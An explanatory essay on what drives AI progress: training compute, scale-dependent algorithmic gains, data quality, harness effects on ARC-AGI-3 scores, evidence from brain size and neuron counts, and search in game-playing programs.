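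Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most work, and real tasks also break the formula's assumptions. An agent that runs its program and sees it fail can fix the mistake, which makes longer tasks feasible than the formula predicts. Steps also vary in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, which suggests that failure often comes from one step the model cannot do. More care on the easy steps would not help with that. The formula explains well why reliability matters so much, but using it to forecast requires measured data on real tasks.

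### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay, written with authors from Google DeepMind, that pre-training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

Pre-training used to make up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, but that share has been falling. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when the essay appeared. Growth that fast can't last once reasoning training takes up a large part of the total, because hardware and money then limit it like everything else.

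A FLOP of reasoning training can also improve capability far more than a FLOP of pre-training, a difference that a single total for training compute does not show. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and guesses that the reasoning training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The score on the hardest GPQA questions nevertheless rose from 48 to 77 per cent, partly because o1 takes longer over each answer.

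Totals also leave out the compute used to train or run other models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and the usual count for the small model excludes the compute used to train the large one. Developers also use existing models to write training text. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's estimates exclude such compute.

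For most closed models, outsiders don't know how many parameters the model has, how much text it was trained on or how the compute was divided between stages. Epoch AI isn't even certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. These gaps limit any forecast based on compute. With a k of 0.168, a threefold error in estimated training compute shifts predicted capability by about 0.18 units. That is roughly 4 points on the Epoch index, or four months of progress at the frontier.

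## What architecture, heuristics and optimisation contribute

Growth in training compute explains only part of recent progress in AI. The rest is usually called "better methods", which covers model design, training procedures, training text and the software around the model. Some people go further and claim that intelligence depends far more on design than on raw computation.

That claim has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, hardware adds little, because a good enough design would be intelligent even on a modest machine, and a large machine would be wasted on a bad design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, comes close to this view when it predicts that a future kind of AI could reach human-level general ability with very little compute. In the weak form, design determines how much capability a given amount of hardware provides. *How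 fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts this as "Hardware and algorithms are complements", meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In his reading of 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation win in the end, and by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a program gain for a while, but much more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. His example from chess is the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by methods that relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalls the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game instead.

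Sutton's argument contradicts the strong form but is compatible with the weak one, because a method that keeps improving as compute grows is itself a design that somebody had to find. Researchers still disagree about how much the better designs have helped, and whether they help equally at every scale.

### Measuring a better design in units of compute

Researchers usually express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3×.

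*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function of scale, f(C). A model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with compute C / f(C). If f(C) is constant, the new method helps a student with one graphics card and a company with a data centre by the same factor. If f(C) rises with C, the company benefits more, and a measurement on small models underestimates the gain on large ones.

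The team began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a system and leave the rest alone. They used a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
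| Encoding word positions as rotations instead of adding a wave pattern | 1.44× |
| A newer function (SwiGLU) inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply. The team also built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the components in roughly their 2017 versions. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T did, because the old engine doesn't suit the new parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Adding up published improvements one by one exaggerates progress in the same way.

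The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, so the AdamW result is a rough estimate of how much better optimisation helps during training. AdamW's advantage over SGD stayed about the same as compute grew. It may depend on tuning, since another group had found only a small gap between the two optimisers once SGD had the right settings. However, training with SGD was noticeably less stable, and the team found it nearly impossible to scale up with larger batches of text, problems that a figure for compute saved does not include.

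### What a steeper slope means

Before the Transformer arrived in 2017, a leading architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. A Transformer can instead look back directly at every earlier token in its input. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

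loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The 1.9 is the irreducible error for the text they used, and the left-hand side is the excess loss, the part that a better model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of a Transformer's excess loss and about 14 per cent of an LSTM's.

The small difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents compounds as loss falls. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer (2 to the power 1/0.093) and about 31,000 times with an LSTM, so each halving widens the gap between them by a factor of about 18. In the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

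On a chart with logarithmic axes, each architecture's results lie close to a straight line. Better optimisers shift the line sideways, and the Transformer also changes its slope. The Retro Transformer's exponent, which sets the slope, was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the changes to the Transformer after 2017 barely affected the slope.

The benefit of switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's also depends on scale. Over most of the relevant range, following Kaplan wastes more compute as the compute budget grows. The team calculated that the switch was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical for a notable model in 2023. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

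The same extrapolation gives 352× for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Everything else contributes 2.6×, including a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Multiplied together, the gains from 2012 to 2023 come to about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

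A developer with a budget of 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20× from the same innovations. The team estimates that hardware improved 32× over ten years, so better chips may have mattered more than better algorithms for small models.

The total of 3,360× is very uncertain. The experiments used at least 10,000 times less compute than the 2023 budget, and a small error in the slope grows when the fit is extrapolated that far. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, holding the fit at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also had little published work on scaling LSTMs to guide them, and better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the two large changes outweigh the small ones is more certain, since it held throughout that range.

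### What this means for the strong and weak forms

The LSTM result supports the weak form. The most valuable design change in the study was worth about 8× on tiny models and hundreds of times as much compute on large ones, so its value depended on having the hardware. Josephson's group reached a similar view from a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, while the review credited scale-dependent advances with 10× to 50× or more. (One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without changing the number of FLOP, so the 3.5× isn't purely a saving in compute.)

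Designs of this sort are also hard to recognise without large computers. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. It seemed to offer little in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models for which memory was not a problem, but it became important as models grew. Such techniques can also help developers do much more with limited hardware. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on restricted H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

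The history of language models therefore offers little support for the strong form, though it doesn't disprove it, because the strong form concerns designs that nobody has found yet. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* itself estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 10 at most. Its prediction that general intelligence can be reached with little compute depends on a future approach that departs from language models.

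If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress should slow when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the slowdown using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, while compute was growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the Transformer. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide, because larger compute budgets could open up algorithms that are useless at today's scale.

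### Better data

An experiment published in September 2026 varied the training text, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done, and found that data had contributed more than algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a small set of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The researchers then trained models on combinations of the two, including the 2019 recipe with 2025 text and vice versa.

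A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so the researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 training data to the 2025 data improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, or by 1.51 per year. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.7, or by 1.24 per year.

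Changing the recipe and the data together gave 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. That is far less than the 44× from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. The researchers still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. These findings are compatible, because two changes can each add a steady number of points to a score without multiplying each other's savings in compute.

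The researchers stress that the 12.0× may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page hurts its performance, whereas a large one can still learn what is useful from messy text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites separate work claiming that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

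The gain from the recipes may be larger than 3.7× at scale. Many recipe changes since 2019 keep very large training runs from breaking down or make long inputs practical, and neither problem is serious at 10^19 FLOP. The choice of benchmark also affects the results. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consisted mostly of questions in ordinary English prose.

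### Why estimates of yearly progress differ so much

Estimates of how fast algorithms and data improve run from 1.57× a year to 60×. Compounded over four years, the difference is enormous.

| Gain per year | What the estimate compares | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Recipes and text of 2019 and 2025, retrained at up to 10^19 FLOP | 6× |
| About 3× | Published language models, 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 80× |
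| About 6× (range 1× to 50×) | Models at the frontier of a combined capability scale | 1,300× |
| 16× to 60× | The cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 66,000× to 13 million× |

The lowest figure comes from retraining at small scale, which misses most gains that grow with compute. The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which fitted a statistical model to published results. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute budgets rose over the years those results cover, and the fit would have counted that growth as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction works out at about 2.1× a year.

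The 6× figure comes from Ho and colleagues. Their combined scale also reflects some gains from post-training, including the training of reasoning models. They got 6× by tracking the most capable models and about 9× by tracking the models that performed best for their compute.

The highest range measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers match an existing model's score with less training compute. They know the score is achievable, and they can often distil a smaller model from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's capability using 3 per cent of the training compute. Whoever trains the second model saves compute, but the saving depends on the first model having already been trained. Part of newer models' scores may also come from training aimed at benchmarks, or from longer thinking, which shifts compute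 from training to use.

Both ends of this range come from the same data. The analysis fitted a separate trend for each level of capability. The median trend was 16× a year and a weighted average was nearly 60×, but individual trends ranged from 2× to 30,000×. The results vary too much to establish a precise rate, but they can show that catch-up is faster than 3× a year.

An informal essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10× a year for efficiency gains once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. It also gives a reason to doubt that rate, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their algorithms look fairly similar. Better data and the growth of compute probably account for much of the difference.

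Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on the starting point. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. Even that constant 2× may be too simple, because Forethought cites estimates of 7× and 20× for mixture-of-experts models at larger scales, with the advantage rising as compute grows. A forecaster should therefore use an estimate that matches the question, such as catch-up rates for how soon a capability will spread to smaller developers. None of the four can be used to measure progress at the frontier with compute held fixed.

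### Why the parts always add up

Many forecasts divide yearly progress into a part from compute and a part from algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' equation, which relates capability to training compute F, the change over a year is

change in capability = k × change in ln(F) + change in b

The researchers can observe the left-hand side, and they estimate k and the growth of compute separately. They then subtract the compute term from the left-hand side to get b, the quality of the methods, which nobody measures directly.

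With the average k, compute accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gains each year, which leaves 0.30 for algorithms. With the Llama 3.1 family's slope of 0.12, compute accounts for 0.18 and algorithms for 0.37. If k were zero, algorithms would account for all 0.55. The two parts add up to 0.55 for any k because the algorithms' share is calculated as the remainder, so the sum is not evidence that the split is right.

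Besides algorithms, the remainder also includes better data, training for particular benchmarks, compute that the records omit, and errors in the compute figures. If a new architecture makes the slope steeper, the remainder also includes some of the benefit of extra compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had too little data to test it and assumed a constant slope.

Converting the remainder into a yearly multiplier magnifies any error in k. The multiplier is exp(change in b / k), where the change in b is the remainder, so a lower k both increases the remainder and divides it by a smaller number. This is why the slopes (k) of the older Llama families give multipliers of 4× and 5× a year, while Llama 3.1's lower slope gives 20×.

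The evidence from recent cheap training runs has the same weakness. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2, and a program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient code and 8× from better data. Only the total comes from observed costs, and the split is a plausible guess chosen to multiply to 600.

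Multiplying separately listed improvements can also go wrong in the other direction, by counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60 per cent. Anyone who counts this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips at 60 per cent has counted the engineers' work twice. The same essay suggests that this may inflate a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

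Checking the algorithmic part requires an estimate that doesn't come from subtraction, which retraining old designs can provide. The 2024 paper's figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times the total Gundlach and colleagues found this way. But with an uncertainty range of 485× to 35,860×, their experiment can neither confirm nor rule out the earlier figure.

### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent with different harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the goal and the rules by experiment, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person.

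The two harnesses differed mainly in what they let the model remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew too long. The headline scores also used different reasoning-effort settings, so a comparison at equal effort is fairer.

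| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the runs where both harnesses solved the game, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

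OpenAI had already traced the mechanism in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect.

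The heuristics here are what the model has learned about a game, such as which objects move and what each control does. They narrow its choices to the few actions worth considering. Astra's notes recorded them in its own compact shorthand, with object positions, rules and planned sequences of moves. The adapter, which contained no knowledge of the games, preserved what the model had already learned, so there was less to search for at the next step.

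So discovering the rules depends on the trained model, while continuing to use them over hundreds of moves depends on both the model and the harness. A good harness could not make up for a weaker model, since Sol reached only 38.3 per cent even with its reasoning retained. The gain from memory also stops once the harness no longer discards useful information.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, and TNW admits that it published this comparison without a caveat. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still an eightfold improvement, and it is the figure to use for a trend in the models themselves.

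## What brains show about size, speed and organisation

Brains vary in size among people and far more among species, so comparing them offers evidence, independent of AI benchmarks, about how hardware affects intelligence. AI Impacts listed both kinds of comparison as promising ways to estimate what an AI would gain from extra hardware, but did not review the research. The main difficulty is that larger brains usually differ from smaller ones in more than size, and nobody can enlarge a brain without changing its wiring.

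### Brain volume and test scores

The first study to compare brain size on scans with IQ scores, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. Later, larger studies found a much weaker link. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with 26,764 people in total and found a correlation of 0.24 among healthy people. At that correlation, brain volume explains about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ (0.24 squared). Someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average.

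The measured correlation between brain size and intelligence depends on how researchers choose and analyse the studies. Pietschnig and colleagues ran 432 defensible versions of the analysis and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Better intelligence tests gave stronger correlations, which suggests that crude tests understate the link. But researchers seem to have published strong results more readily than weak ones, and the team thinks its own estimate is somewhat inflated.

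Nave, Jung and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance for *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2018) to avoid selective publication. Among 13,608 British adults, the correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.19 after adjustment for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. Brain volume explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scores beyond what those factors explained. The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to as much as 0.25.

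In that sample, people with an extra 100 cm³ of brain scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, or about 2 IQ points. At that rate, if a typical brain is about 1,500 cm³, doubling its size would add about 30 points, which is not far from the 20 points per doubling that AI Impacts made up for its thought experiment. But no healthy person has a brain twice the average size, and the link seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes of the sample.

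Other features of the brain may also offset size. Men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, but Nave and colleagues found only small sex differences on their cognitive tests. They suggest that women's thicker cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) may be one feature that compensates.

### Whether size is the cause

Families with better food and health care might raise children with both larger brains and higher test scores. Comparing siblings removes most such differences between families. Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues found essentially no correlation between brain size and test scores within 36 pairs of siblings (*Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*). With so few pairs, chance could shift the correlation by about 0.3 in either direction, enough to hide a modest link.

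*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Within families, the correlation with test scores was 0.18 for brain volume and 0.19 for head circumference, after correction for measurement error. The sibling with the larger brain therefore tends to score higher. This also counts against the idea that the link exists only because intelligent people tend to marry people with large brains. Such marriages could put both sets of genes into the same family, but siblings inherit genes at distant sites independently, so this would not explain why the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher.

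Genetic studies can also test the direction of cause. If brain size affects intelligence, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should usually raise test scores too. A variant that raises scores need not enlarge the brain, because it might work in another way, such as by changing the connections between neurons. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the genetic sites most strongly linked to brain volume had effects in the same direction on intelligence. Only 62 per cent of the 243 sites most strongly linked to intelligence had effects in the same direction on brain volume.

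The pattern weakens when larger studies add more sites for brain size. Lee and Morris still consider a causal link probable, but suggest that total volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. *Mendelian randomisation*, which uses inherited variants as a substitute for an experiment, has produced evidence of causation in both directions. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* reports that greater brain volume raises cognitive ability, although the size of the effect varied with the variant used. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* reports an effect of cognitive ability on the volume inside the skull. Variants that influence both traits by separate routes could produce both results. Brains also adapt to how people use them, for example in school, so part of the correlation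 might exist because learning changes anatomy.

The evidence suggests that brain size, or something closely tied to it, has a small causal effect on intelligence. It doesn't show what would happen if a brain gained tissue and nothing else changed.

### Neurons and wiring across species

Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counting those in small samples. Her group reported in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014) that an African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but that almost 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. The human cortex, which handles much of our reasoning and planning, weighs about half as much as the elephant's but has nearly three times as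 many neurons.

Birds show the opposite pattern. A macaw's brain weighs a quarter as much as a macaque monkey's, but *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016) reports that the macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, than the monkey has in its cortex.

| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
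|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

This is because neurons get larger as brains get larger in some groups of animals, but stay small in others. Herculano-Houzel's counts imply that having ten times as many neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kg.

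Dense packing also shortens the connections between neurons, so signals arrive sooner and the wiring takes up less space. Wiring becomes a serious problem as brains grow. If every neuron were connected to a fixed share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Large brains avoid this by keeping most connections local, so their performance depends on which regions have long-distance links.

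Neuron numbers help to explain some behaviour that brain weight does not. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species on tasks such as getting food out of a transparent tube, where the animal has to resist grabbing at the food through the wall and reach round to the open end. Absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to body size. But when other researchers gave the tube task to ravens, whose brains weigh only about 14 grams, the birds did as well as chimpanzees. Ravens, like parrots, have densely packed neurons. However, both ravens and chimpanzees solve the task almost every time, so it can't show which species is more capable.

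Neuron counts are also an imperfect guide to intelligence. One study, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Whales are hard to test, but nothing known about their behaviour suggests that they reason better than people. The number of neurons is a better measure of a brain's hardware than weight, but it still leaves out much of the brain's organisation.

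### Reaction time and general ability

People with higher intelligence scores react slightly faster on average, even when the task requires almost no thought. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) tested about 900 Scots in their fifties. Scores on a general intelligence test correlated at −0.31 with the time people took to press a button when a signal appeared, and at −0.49 when they had to choose among four buttons. Reaction time on the choice task explained about 24 per cent of the variance in scores, four times as much as brain volume does in the combined studies. However, larger brains don't seem to be faster. Nave and colleagues found no significant correlation between brain volume and reaction time in a symbol-matching game.

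Reaction time depends on the speed of signals in the brain, but also on how alert a person is and how quickly they notice the cue, choose a response and move a finger. Several studies have found that people's slowest responses predict their intelligence scores better than their fastest ones do, which suggests that lapses of attention account for part of the correlation between reaction time and intelligence. Better overall brain health could also improve both speed and reasoning without one causing the other.

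In *Faster, but Not Smarter* (2018), Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues gave volunteers nicotine to increase their mental speed. The nicotine shortened reaction times but didn't improve intelligence scores. This experiment is better evidence about cause than any correlation, though it can't rule out a benefit from a much larger speed-up.

A brain that ran twice as fast in every respect would do better on some timed tests. On the two-minute test that Nave's team used, it could do four minutes' worth of thinking, so anyone who normally ran out of time would probably score higher. But the extra speed wouldn't help them with a question they couldn't solve even with unlimited time.

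### Why human ancestors' brains grew

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', and our ancestors' brains grew by a similar factor over about five million years. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this history to ask how much a mind gains from additional hardware. He attributes most of the difference in intelligence to better "algorithms", meaning how the brain is organised and how it processes information. He reasons that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to produce human intelligence, the change would probably have taken far less time.

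Yudkowsky's argument about returns starts from the brain's energy use, about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking had little value or extra neurons added little thinking, evolution should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better organisation made each additional bit of brain more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

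The value of spending more energy on the brain can be written as a product:

value of extra energy = neurons per unit of energy × thinking per extra neuron × offspring per unit of thinking

A brain should grow as long as this product exceeds what the same energy would achieve elsewhere in the body. Better organisation raises the second term, but growth could also have other causes. Cooked or richer food would make energy less scarce, so a large brain would take less away from growth or immunity. Competition with increasingly clever rivals would raise the third term, because the same improvement in thinking would bring more offspring. Culture could also raise it, because a good learner gains more when there are more useful skills to learn.

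Researchers disagree about how much social competition contributed. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other social measures did. But they compared living species, and human ancestors may have faced unusual pressures.

The fossil record therefore implies that additional brain tissue provided enough benefit to outweigh its disadvantages, but it doesn't establish that better wiring raised the returns to brain size. The benefit depends on how much extra tissue improves thinking and how much better thinking improves reproduction, and the record doesn't show which of these effects increased. Yudkowsky himself separates the two, and says that the history provides very little evidence about the returns to a larger brain running the same algorithms.

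He draws a firmer conclusion against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. Human evolution needed only about a fourfold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one, along with better organisation. This rules out some pessimistic models but not diminishing returns, because a fourfold increase is two doublings, and each doubling might have added the same amount of intelligence. Without a unit for the difference in intelligence between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, we can't tell from the record whether returns diminished.

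It is also unclear why human brains stopped getting larger as they evolved. Larger heads make birth more dangerous, but Yudkowsky doubts that this set a hard limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently. Extra thinking may have become less useful, or extra brain tissue may have stopped adding much to it.

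Human achievements are an unreliable measure of what brain growth added. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can use language to build on one another's discoveries. Acquiring the ability to accumulate knowledge for the first time might bring an enormous gain that later improvements can't repeat. Yudkowsky also considers the reply that human communication is still very limited, so a species that could copy complete skills between minds might gain much more.

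### From brains to machines

The 6 per cent of variance explained by brain volume can't be used to estimate what machines gain from hardware. The figures from Nave's team imply that brain volume has a standard deviation of about 150 cm³, or roughly a tenth of a typical brain. A factor that varies so little can't explain much of the difference between people, even if large changes in it would have large effects. By contrast, training compute at the frontier of language models grew about 5,000-fold in the period that Mertens and colleagues studied.

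The limits on brain growth, such as the width of the birth canal and the immune system's competing need for energy, don't apply to data centres either, although data centres do need chips and electricity. Developers can also train larger and smaller models with the same design and compare them, which evolution never did cleanly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that predicting the arrival of AI from growth in computing power looked pointless, because better algorithms keep changing how much a given amount of hardware can do. Scaling laws have since made a model's prediction error fairly predictable within a fixed design, but his objection still applies to forecasts that span several designs.

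Brains provide independent evidence that organisation affects the value of hardware, adding to the evidence from scale-dependent methods in AI. Yudkowsky points out that the value of better organisation also depends on the amount of hardware. He compares this to a $1 million improvement that makes everything in a company 1 per cent more efficient, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a small brain or model might gain too little from a better algorithm to justify the resources it needs.

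An elephant has more neurons than a human, and a macaque has a much heavier brain than a macaw, yet neither neuron count nor brain weight reliably ranks animals by intelligence. If a machine matched a human brain's estimated operations per second, a forecaster could conclude even less about its intelligence, because its design differs from a human brain's far more than an elephant brain's does.

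## Spending more computation on each answer

The same chess program plays better with a minute per move than with a second. A language model can also improve its answers by writing out more intermediate steps first. Both gains tend to shrink as the thinking gets longer, and the reason is clearest in games.

### Guided search

A game-playing program combines an evaluation, which proposes moves and judges positions, with a search, which looks at what could follow. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a neural network as its evaluation. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small program of the same kind. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then explores one line of play after another, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

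Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found for the move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has barely explored. If the network gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply, Q falls and the program uses more of its remaining search on other moves.

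Exponential growth in computation gives roughly linear growth in how many turns a program can look ahead. With w possible moves at each turn, there are w^d ways for the next d turns to go. In chess, w is about 35. *Research Re* (2024) considers a program that examines a million positions a second and has three minutes per move, the tournament allowance. It can examine 180 million positions in that time, which is enough to look only five or six turns ahead. Looking one turn further would take 35 times the computation, and a computer ten times as fast would add about two-thirds of a turn.

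A good evaluation reduces the computation needed to search each extra turn. If the program could safely ignore all but three moves at each turn, the same 180 million positions would reach 17 turns ahead. The number of positions would still grow exponentially, but each further turn would multiply it by 3 instead of 35.

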